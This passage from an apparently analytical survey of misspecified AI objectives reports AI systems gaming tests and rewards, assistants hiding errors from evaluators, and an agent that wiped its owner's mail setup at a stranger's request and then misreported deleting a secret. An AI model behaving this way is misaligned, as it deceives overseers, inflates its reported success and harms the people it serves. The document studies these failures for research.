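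A similar caution applies to their boat race. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single rewarded tile, which looked much like the boat's behavior in 2016. But it earned an average reward of only 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07. The two models rank in the same order on the hidden measure, where GPT-5-mini scored 12.66 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42. GPT-5-mini also did badly by the coarse objective, so the objective's coarseness does not explain its failure.

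Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the reward, which widened the gap between the reward and the hidden measure. They blame poor exploration, because the models were competent enough at the start to settle into a rewarding habit before they found the safe policy. In the box environment, better exploration would not be enough, because an agent that found the safe path would learn that the path earns less reward.

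### Nine proxies and larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, designed nine faulty proxies and then trained agents of different sizes on them. They used four simulations, which covered road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies into three classes:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy contains the same considerations as the true reward, but in the wrong proportions.
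- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures too small an area or too short a time.

| Simulation | Class | Proxy | Did larger agents earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes |
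| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed, not journey time | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed near the merge only | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Health risk, not cost | Yes |

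Misweighting is a different error from describing states too coarsely. Suppose journey time and acceleration should count equally, and lower scores are better. One way of driving scores 20 for time and 10 for acceleration, and another scores 24 and 2. The true totals are 30 and 26, so the second is better. If the proxy gives acceleration only a tenth of its correct weight, the totals become 21 and 24.2, and the proxy favours the first. The proxy already scores each combination of time and acceleration separately, so splitting those combinations further would not change either total. Any weight above half the correct one would restore the correct order.

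A weight of exactly zero on acceleration is different because it merges states that differ only in acceleration. The pandemic proxy that ignores political cost also merges states, and Pan and colleagues classify it as ontological misspecification.

Average speed groups different traffic states together in a less obvious way. Nine cars moving at 30 and one standing still have an average speed of 27, which is higher than that of ten cars moving at 25, although the stationary car never arrives. In the ramp example above, smaller agents let cars join the highway, but larger ones blocked them. The designer could rank blocking last by splitting each average by whether any car is stuck, but measuring journey time is simpler. The proxy that covers only the merge ignores traffic elsewhere, and measuring the other roads would fix this.

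In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly once agents reached a certain size, so a designer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly while the proxy stayed about the same. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement also eventually lowered the true reward, so the "No" in that row applies only to the agent's size.

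The true reward fell for four of the five ontological and scope proxies, but for only one of the four misweighting proxies. This is consistent with the idea that merged states are the more dangerous fault, but nine proxies are too few to establish it. If the five falls were assigned to the nine proxies at random, four or more would be among the ontological and scope proxies one time in six.

Two of the falls also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They lost true reward because the public may resent restrictions imposed before it sees an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judge this as a patient seeking the cheapest treatment would,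 pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The safer treatment then counts as worse if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. The agent's recommendation was right for the many patients who would happily pay that.

### Rewards learned from a partial view

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has since become a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs or runs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains on the predicted reward. But people can compare only what they see, so they treat different runs that look alike as the same.

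Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The evaluators see only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it. Suppose they value a hidden failure at 1 less than an open one. If the log mentions only the drivers, either the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried the second package and hid the failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely will value the log at −2, which is higher than the −4 for an open failure.

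If the second installation succeeds half the time, the assistant's plans compare as follows.

| Plan | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try the second package and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second package and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Training on this feedback favours hiding errors, although hiding them scores lower than showing them under the full description. The value of −2 fails, as any single number did for "delivered", because the right average depends on the act. If the assistant always tries the second package and always hides failures, a short log always means a hidden failure, worth −5. Lang and colleagues point out that evaluators who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would value it correctly, but they call this case unrealistic.

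It would help if evaluators were more suspicious, because hiding a failure stops being worthwhile once they put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. At 90%, they value the short log at −4.4, which is worse than an open failure.

But evaluators' suspicion can cause a different mistake. If the second installation succeeds only one time in ten, the best plan is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, while an open attempt is worth −2.5. Suspicious evaluators still value the short log at −4.4, even when the assistant has hidden nothing, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up true value so that evaluators underestimate it less. They call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant looks better by making evaluators overestimate it more.

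They also prove that these are the only ways to go wrong when each state always produces the same observation. A policy that is best according to the feedback but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that the feedback would not select.

A designer might try to correct for the evaluators' limited view by modeling how it affects their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four settings where ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy. The correction led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these results to luck. In the fourth, whose values match those in the table, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so to learn what evaluators think of suppressing errors in that case, the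 designer would have to show them more than the log.

Learned rewards can also fail for reasons that have little to do with merged states. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) presents a framework for users who choose a reward while holding false beliefs about the agent. It describes cases in which no reward would meet the user's expectations in both the user's model and the agent's. A more detailed reward would not help in these cases, because the error is in the user's beliefs.

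*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and some feature that raters happen to reward. In one example, training on this mixture lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive before training.

Van Roy discusses an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's choices between short clips. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and people would naturally prefer clips that get closer to the key. The learning method treated their choices as evidence of immediate reward, so it assigned a reward to the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed up and stayed there. "The top of the ladder" is a precise description of the state, but the reward assigned to it was wrong because it included the value of getting the key later. Van Roy describes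 a method that estimates future value separately from reward.

### Programs that pass the tests

Developers often train and evaluate coding agents by running tests on their programs. The description "the tests pass" covers both correct programs and programs fitted to the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, defines "visible-test overfitting" as writing code for the particular examples in the tests instead of for the task. On a hard task, the objective favours an overfitted program because it earns the full reward for less work. A user would rank a correct program far above it, and might even prefer a program that visibly fails, because nobody would use that one by mistake. Better tests can distinguish correct programs from overfitted ones, but only by the differences that someone has thought to test.

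Measuring how often this happens requires a finer description than the reward uses. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures confirmed cheating as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, just as the delivery robot's breakage rate was a share of the parcels that arrived. If it used all attempts instead, a model that never passed the visible tests would look honest. The paper also warns that a program may pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones because of a bug rather than cheating.

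*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scores each program with a leaky evaluator, which supplies the training reward, and a strict one, which is used only for auditing. If every program that passes the strict evaluator also passes the leaky one, the gap between the two pass rates is the share of programs that the reward wrongly counts as successes.

Reported rates vary a great deal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects several for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI:

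- METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of software repairs. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution.
- Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for overstated success and evasion of monitoring. It rated nearly 2% of them as severe.

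Cursor's figure shows that whether a cell is too coarse depends on what it is used for. A retrieved solution can be a good repair, so a user who wants working software may not care where it came from. But "solved" is too coarse for measuring the model's ability, because it groups retrieved solutions with those the model worked out itself.

The *system cards* that laboratories publish with new models often include tests on impossible tasks, which a program can pass only by cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates do not measure how many passing programs are fitted to the tests in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

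Newer models have done much better on some measures. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a test of whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is hard or impossible, the rate of doing so fell from 48.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's card, reports that the rate of dishonest summaries of code fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

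Rogero finds mixed evidence that more capable coding agents cheat more, a pattern that Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Cursor saw this pattern except among GPT models, and it also appeared on the benchmark ImpossibleBench except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it also has less need to because it can solve more tasks honestly.

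Telling a model about the missing distinction does not reliably fix the problem. In a 2025 test that Rogero cites, METR found cheating in 80% of runs. The rate was the same when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

A coarse test can also mislead when nobody cheats. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, describes the software security company Endor Labs' benchmark of 200 security repairs. Fable 5 produced working code on 59.8% of the tasks and secure code on 19.0%. So on at least 40.8% of the tasks, the code worked but was not secure. An objective based on whether code works would count all of these as successes, and adding a security test would exclude them.

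### An agent that wiped its mail setup

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break language-model agents that had email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher gave a fictional password to an agent that belonged to someone else and asked it to keep the secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email.

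The agent had no tool for deleting messages. After more pressure, it offered to reset its local email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The researcher approved this twice. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the setup. The agent reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the *frame problem*, the old difficulty of getting a program to work out what an action changes and what it doesn't. On that reading, the agent's model of the world was too coarse, because it used "account reset" both for erasing the message everywhere and for erasing only the local copy. Distinguishing the two would have given even an agent that cared only about the secret a reason not to reset the account, because the owner could still read the message afterward.

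The loss of the owner's mail is harder to explain by a coarse description of states. The agent called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests that its description already marked the option as drastic. If so, it gave too little weight to the owner's interests or too much to a request from somebody with no authority over it. Shapira and colleagues also suggest a conflict between secrecy and obedience to the owner, though they say that the case does not establish one. The agent may also have overlooked better options, such as asking the researcher to change the password. Describing states more finely would not have added that option to the ones it considered.

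The most plausible explanation is that the agent failed to delete the message because its model was coarse, and was willing to sacrifice the mail because its objective was bad. The evidence for a bad objective is thin, because an agent's words are a poor guide to how it made a decision. One could test this directly by telling the agent beforehand that the reset would leave the message with the provider and cut off the owner's mail. If it still chose the reset, the objective would be at fault.

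In another case from the study, an agent refused when a researcher asked directly for a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it provided the full text, including the number. The description "share the email" covers both harmless messages and ones that contain private data. The agent's refusal of the direct request suggests that a finer description would have been enough to prevent the disclosure, though the two requests came from an informal trial, not a controlled experiment.

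### Explaining failures after the fact

Laidlaw (2025) opens the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat race, and remarks of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it". Çağatan and Zhao note that researchers discovered most known cases after the fact. This makes the cases weaker evidence about coarse objectives, because whenever a system does something unwelcome, we can name a difference between what happened and what the designer wanted, and say that the objective should have taken it into account. Even a misweighted reward can seem too coarse if we describe the result as "too much acceleration" and overlook that the reward already measured acceleration.

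The condition for a reversal follows from arithmetic, but cases can show how often real objectives meet it and whether splitting the merged states changes what the system does. The evidence on both questions is better where researchers chose the distinction before running the system. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious evaluators must be before hiding errors no longer benefits an agent, and their trained agents changed their behavior at exactly that level. In a second example, about an assistant that can produce needlessly long logs, the predictions were right in all but four cases. Pan and colleagues also chose their proxies in advance, and found that the Riverraid penalty for shooting did no harm as agents grew larger, a kind of result that researchers looking only for failures would miss.

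These cases are small simulations, and the impossible coding tasks are designed to elicit cheating. They show that merging states can lead to wrong actions, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Few of them test whether refining the objective fixes the problem, which would require training the same system once on the coarse objective and once on the refined one. The coding environment with a leaky and a strict evaluator provides both objectives, but its single-agent experiments train only on the leaky one.

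## Carrying an objective over to a finer model

The people who set up the boat race could have rewritten its objective by hand once they saw what was missing. A system that keeps learning poses another problem, because its description of the world may become more detailed after its designers have set the objective. Suppose the delivery robot starts with "delivered" and "not delivered" and later learns to tell parcels delivered intact from those delivered broken. Its objective assigns 10 to "delivered" but no value to either new state, so the robot cannot plan with its better model until it has those values.

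### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of states in its model. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. The old utility function takes old states as its inputs, so it is undefined for the new ones.

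Defining utility on the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the environment, and an agent whose utility depends only on its readings may tamper with whatever produces them.

De Blanc instead translates each new state into the old model. A map φ assigns each new state s a probability distribution over the old states o, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

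$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new one. The two maps are good if each model can stand in for the other. For instance, we can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as the new model does directly. The method picks the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch:

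$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ hold the old and new models' transition probabilities for action x, A₀ and A₁ hold their probabilities for each sensor reading, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. (The paper prints extra factors in the two sensor terms, but those products have the wrong dimensions. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

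De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting points and found several local optima. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with a second goal added for comparison.

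| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third of four places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, the answer de Blanc finds most intuitive. The second goal is harder to carry over because the third of the four places was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and it is unclear from the old goal which one its author wanted. The map nevertheless favors the place next to the right end.

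De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the translation works worst for the middle place that the new model adds, which comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and it does not cover a change of sensors or motors, continuous models, or models that divide time differently. A more basic problem for the delivery robot is that every new value is an average of old values, so it must lie between 0 and 10, and no map can give a broken parcel −20. If broken and intact parcels both map to "delivered", both are worth 10, and the robot keeps taking the fast route.

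### Why the old number cannot settle the new ones

The old value of 10 can instead be an average of the two new values. The new values can then lie outside the old range, but many pairs average to 10. In the table below, "not delivered" is still worth 0, and the routes have the same probabilities of delivery and breakage as before.

| Intact | Broken | Weights that give an average of 10 | Fast route | Slow route | Best action |
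|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Any | 9.5 | 8 | Fast route |
| 12 | −8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.8 | 9.28 | Slow route |
| 15 | −985 | 0.995 and 0.005 | −365.75 | −4 | Leave the parcel at the depot |

The first row might suit socks, and the last row might suit a drug that becomes dangerous if its vial cracks. All three rows are consistent with "delivered = 10".

Knowing the weights would not be enough to choose a route either. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the first two rows both remain possible, and the best route differs between them. With those weights, the slow route is best whenever a broken parcel is worth less than about 6.1, and only new information about the designer's values can show whether its worth is below that threshold.

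The designer's past behavior may not provide that information. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's valuation of an outcome as the judgment they would make if they encountered it, so people can have values about things they have never considered. On this view, the designer may already value a broken parcel at −20 without having thought about breakage. But many sets of values fit any given behavior, so an AI that learns values from behavior has to extrapolate to cases like this one.

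### Theories of growing awareness

Economists and philosophers have studied how an agent should change its attitudes under *growing awareness*, when it notices new possibilities. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement from *expansion*, where the agent notices a possibility that its list left out.

The best-known rule is *reverse Bayesianism*, from the paper of the same name by Karni and Vierø (2010). In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent that rules out some states raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. Similarly, when new states appear, an agent following reverse Bayesianism lowers the probabilities of all the old states in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

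Suppose a robot lists two outcomes for the fast route, "at the door" with probability 0.95 and "back at the depot" with probability 0.05, and then learns that thieves sometimes take parcels. If it gives theft a probability of 0.1, the other two probabilities fall to 0.855 and 0.045, which keeps their ratio at 19 to 1. Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as before, so those outcomes keep their utilities. Their theory doesn't determine how likely or how bad theft is. They respond to the point about likelihood by saying that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either.

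Steele and Stefánsson deny that the ratios must always stay the same. One of their counterexamples comes from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that every coin of this type has a lion on its tails side. You give heads and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. The probability of "lion" should fall while that of heads stays at 0.5, which changes their ratio. A defender of fixed ratios could say that you first became aware of the new design, keeping the ratio fixed, and then revised your probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because nothing happens between the two steps to justify the revision.

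Karni and Vierø's model does not allow an outcome such as "delivered" to split. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, does allow this. Six axioms based on Savage's lead to three rules for an agent whose lists of states and outcomes change:

1. Outcomes that are on both lists keep their utilities, apart from a possible change of zero and unit.
2. Events that are on both lists keep their relative probabilities.
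3. Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have probabilities that never change.

Suppose a robot's list has "delivered" at 10, "left with a neighbor" at 6, "returned" at 0 and "lost" at −5, and "delivered" then splits into "intact" and "broken". Under the first rule, the three remaining outcomes must keep their order and the 6-to-5 ratio of the gaps between them, so 6, 0 and −5 could become 60, 0 and −50. The rule does not limit the values of "intact" and "broken". The old 10 need not lie between them, because Dietrich's rules allow a merged outcome to have a higher utility than either of its parts.

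The second rule leaves all the robot's probabilities unchanged in this case, because only its outcomes have split. The designer can use the third rule to measure the missing values, though the rule does not supply them. A gamble on a coin toss has the same odds before and after the change, so the designer can still compare a broken parcel with gambles on the old outcomes.

Dietrich also describes a stricter "classical" agent, for whom the utility of a merged outcome is always a weighted average of the utilities of its parts. All three rows of the table satisfy this condition. Dietrich questions whether such an agent is realistic, since it would have to value "delivered" as if it had already considered the difference between broken and intact parcels. Even this agent can reverse its choice of route after the split, because its weights are the same for every act.

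Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle, *Preference Awareness Reflection*, for agents who expect their awareness to grow. If you predict that you will only become more aware, you should not predict that your preference between two actions will change. So if you expect your better-informed self to prefer the slow route, you should prefer it now.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, derive a version for the values of outcomes. When the agent is sure to gain awareness, and expects neither its probabilities for the listed events nor anything else about it to change, the current value of an outcome should equal its expected future value:

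$$v(x)=\sum_i P(v_i^+)\,v_i^+(x)$$

Here each vᵢ⁺ is a value function that the agent might have once it is more aware. Suppose a designer suspects that the description "delivered" leaves out something important but does not know what. The designer thinks there is a 60% chance that they will later still value a fast delivery at 10 and a 40% chance that they will value it at −5, so its value now should be 4. If the possible future values of a slow delivery are 10 and 9, with the same probabilities, its value now should be 9.6. The fast route then scores 3.8 and the slow route 7.68, so the designer should choose the slow route, even without knowing what the description leaves out.

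The argument for the preference principle is that people who violate it would pay to stop their better-informed selves from choosing freely. Steele and Stefánsson consider the objection that this can be reasonable, as when a tired parent of toddlers has a vasectomy to avoid giving in to a later wish for another child. They reply that the parent's later self may have forgotten what small children are like, whereas a self who has only become more aware knows more. They also concede that the principle for outcome values may rarely apply. An AI system whose objective shifts during the same training that refines its model would not meet the conditions.

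The principle does not provide the 60% and 40%, or limit how much values can change after a surprise. The designer might get rough probabilities from how often earlier objectives left something out. An observer can sometimes infer from an agent's choices how bad it expects the unknown to be. Suppose the fast route scores 1.5 more than the slow one on the known outcomes, and a designer who gives a 10% chance to something unlisted still chooses the slow route. The designer must then expect the unlisted outcome to be at least 0.9 × 1.5/0.1 = 13.5 worse on the fast route than on the slow one. Karni and Vierø (2016) develop a formal theory in which agents assign utility to consequences they cannot yet describe.

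There is no agreed rule for changing beliefs when awareness grows. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew examines the main arguments for the usual rule for responding to evidence and finds that they support different rules for growing awareness.

### Locating what people value in a learned model

Dietrich's rules and de Blanc's method both start from lists of states that a theorist can write down. A system that learns its own model may have no readable list of states, and the people it serves have never written down theirs. Locating human concepts in such a model is often called *ontology identification*.

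John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is difficult even if people are perfectly rational. A *latent variable* is something that a model infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People's values mostly depend on latent variables in their own models. They care about other people's actual happiness, not just the evidence of it they see, but "happiness" is still a concept in their model of the world. An AI's model might have no matching variable, as in Wentworth's extreme example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

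An AI that plans with the person's model inherits that model's mistakes, but the AI's own model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs. Wentworth gives an example of a naive solution that fails badly, in which an AI learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in the news, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

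People already have ways of dealing with the discovery that something they cared about does not exist. A commenter on the post argues that an AI should learn which of these ways people endorse, and objects to looking for a general method of matching concepts and imposing it from outside. The commenter says the AI should also learn which beliefs people would endorse on reflection, because otherwise it could have the correct utility function but act on predictions that people have no reason to trust.

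More recent work identifies some cases in which a match must exist. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which, if two agents make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different latent variables, one agent's latent variables must be a function of the other's. Roughly, a latent variable is *natural* if separate parts of the data are independent given its value, and each part alone is enough to work out that value. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions when the data are two long series of tosses. Given the bias, neither series helps to predict the other, and either one reveals the bias almost exactly. Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorems still hold, with some error, when the conditions are approximately true.

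This is encouraging for concepts like "broken", which show up in many observations. But improving a model usually changes its predictions. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that getting from one end to the other takes three steps, and the new model predicts four, so the two models do not meet the paper's starting assumption. Even a perfect match for "broken" would only let the robot identify which parcels are broken, not judge how bad that is.

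The relevant distinction may also be missing from the learned model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts learned models into six categories by what their internal states are for, such as predicting what will happen, representing which changes the system can control, or remembering the past. That purpose determines what a model keeps and discards. A model built to represent what the robot can control might therefore discard information about damage that happened before the robot picked the parcel up, even though the customer cares about that damage. No translation could recover the distinction from the model's states, so the designer would have to change the model.

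### Rewards for states that never occur

A learned model can also contain states that never occur in reality. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) studies what reward a system should assign to them. In the test game, Shooter, a ship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, hitting a target in the center adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. Each kind of hit produces a different explosion pattern.

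The system learns to predict the next screen one pixel at a time, using only the nearby pixels. If the area it uses is too small, it cannot predict an explosion correctly and produces a garbled image. That image never appears in the real game, so ordinary data cannot determine its reward, and a reward function that is correct for every real screen could give it any value. The obvious choice, a function that checks for the exact explosions, gives no points for the hit. Talvitie argues that the garbled image of a central hit should get 20 points, because the hit would earn that in the game.

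Talvitie proves a limit on how far a flawed model can misjudge the value of a plan:

$$\text{error}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,E\,\bigl|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\bigr|$$

Here sₜ is the real state at step t and zₜ is the model's state after the same actions. R is the true reward, R̂ is the learned one, and γ is the discount. The result holds for environments without randomness, when the system chooses actions in its simulated runs without using the state. The limit depends only on whether the rewards match, so a model can predict the wrong states and still be useful for planning.

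One approach is to run the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and train the system to give each simulated image the reward that the real game gave at that step. When the model could not predict explosions, a planner using the "perfect" reward function failed, and one whose rewards were learned only from real screens did poorly. A planner with rewards trained on the simulated images did about as well as it would have with a perfect model.

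The same idea applies to a delivery robot whose model sometimes predicts a half-crushed box that never occurs in reality. If 70% of the parcels are really broken when the model predicts such a box, the state should be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. But the robot can learn this value only if the rewards for real parcels are already correct. If its training reward is 10 for every delivery, it will learn to value the half-crushed box at 10 too.

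### Whether to carry over a utility function

De Blanc suggests that designers translate the utility function to every model the agent might adopt before turning the agent on. They could then check some of the translations beforehand, and the agent would have less room to reinterpret its goals in a convenient way.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, keeps expected utility but rejects *reductive utility*, the view that a utility function assigns values to complete descriptions of the world and everything else gets its value from them. One difficulty with this view is that even a simple preference may correspond to a function that no program can compute. For example, suppose an agent values the world at 1 if someone presses a button at some point in an endless future, and at 0 if no one ever does. A program that reads through the world's history can stop when it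 finds a press, but it can never confirm that there will be none. The agent can still estimate how likely a press is and prefer actions that make it more likely.

Demski favors an approach based on Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent values events directly and does not need a most detailed level of description. When the agent notices a new distinction, it splits an event, estimates the value and probability of each part, and adjusts its estimates until they are consistent. It can therefore care about parcels without any view about atoms, and it does not face a crisis when its theory of physics changes.

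Defenders of ordinary utility functions can answer the complaint that complete worlds are too detailed to think about. A person can define a function on all complete worlds without imagining each one, just as they can define squaring without listing every number. An agent can also assign probabilities to groups of detailed worlds that share some feature. These points help a designer less if they have to write the function before knowing which features will matter.

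Demski's approach seems better suited to an agent whose model keeps changing, because it treats the old values as estimates the agent can revise. But requiring the estimates to be consistent with each other does not determine which of them should change. Suppose the robot learns that 40% of its fast deliveries arrive broken. It is confident that an intact delivery is worth 10 and also trusts its old value of 10 for fast deliveries in general. Jeffrey's rule then requires 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × b = 10, where b is the value of a broken parcel, so the robot concludes that b is 10 and that breakage does no harm. To reach the right answer, it has to doubt its old value for fast deliveries and ask the designer or a customer about broken parcels.

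## Whether to refine before acting

The robot that learned about breakage had to ask somebody what a broken parcel is worth. Asking takes time, and a designer could keep splitting states forever, so it helps to know when another distinction is worth making. London and Mohseni prove that if clarifying one's values requires no time or effort, doing so before choosing always leads to better results on average. The proof depends on two assumptions, and a badly written objective can violate both.

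### The theorem

London and Mohseni use Jeffrey's framework, in which an act is a proposition that the agent can split. The agent splits the act A that it currently ranks highest into two ways of doing it, A ∧ B₁ and A ∧ B₂. For example, the arborist might split "share the orange" according to who gets the rind. Before refining, the agent does not know what utilities u₁ and u₂ it will give the two versions, or how likely the first version is given A (call this q), but it has probabilities for the possible values of u₁, u₂ and q.

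The first assumption is the *Refinement Reflection Principle*. Like Steele and Stefánsson's principle for outcomes, it requires the present value of an act to equal its expected value after refinement:

$$U_0(A)=E\bigl[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\bigr]$$

The second assumption, *refinement uncertainty*, is that the agent gives some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.

The larger of two values is never below their weighted average, and it is above the average if the values differ and both weights are positive. The agent thinks the values of the two versions of A might differ, so the expected value of the better version is higher than the expected average. By the reflection principle, that expected average is the present value of A, so the agent expects to gain by refining and then picking the better version.

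Suppose an act is worth 6 and its rival is worth 5. With probability one half, refining will show that the act has two equally likely versions worth 9 and 3. Otherwise, it will show that both versions are worth 6. The act's average value is 6 in either case, so the reflection principle holds. If the agent can pick the version, it gets 9 or 6 with equal probability, so refining raises its expected value from 6 to 7.5.

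In one place the paper defines an act's value as its probability times its utility, but the theorem and proof compare plain utilities, and the result holds only for those. Jeffrey's framework assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts. If the agent thinks it 60% likely to choose the first act, which has utility 6, the product is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. If that act splits into two equally likely versions with utilities 9 and 3, the products are 2.7 and 0.9. The highest product falls from 3.6 to 2.7, even though the agent now has an option worth 9.

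### When chance picks the version

The proof also assumes that the agent can choose each version as a separate act. If chance picks the version, the act is worth 6 on average whatever the agent learns by refining, so the agent still prefers it to the rival and the gain from refining is zero.

Many distinctions that matter for an AI objective are between outcomes the agent cannot simply choose. A delivery robot, for example, can choose its route but not simply that the parcel arrives intact. Refining the description to include such a distinction can help only if it might change which act is best. Suppose the agent's preferred act has an average value of 6 and its rival has a value of 5. If refining would show, with equal probability, that the preferred act's average is 8 or 4, the agent would keep the act at 8 and switch to the rival at 4. The expected value would then be (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5,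 a gain of 0.5.

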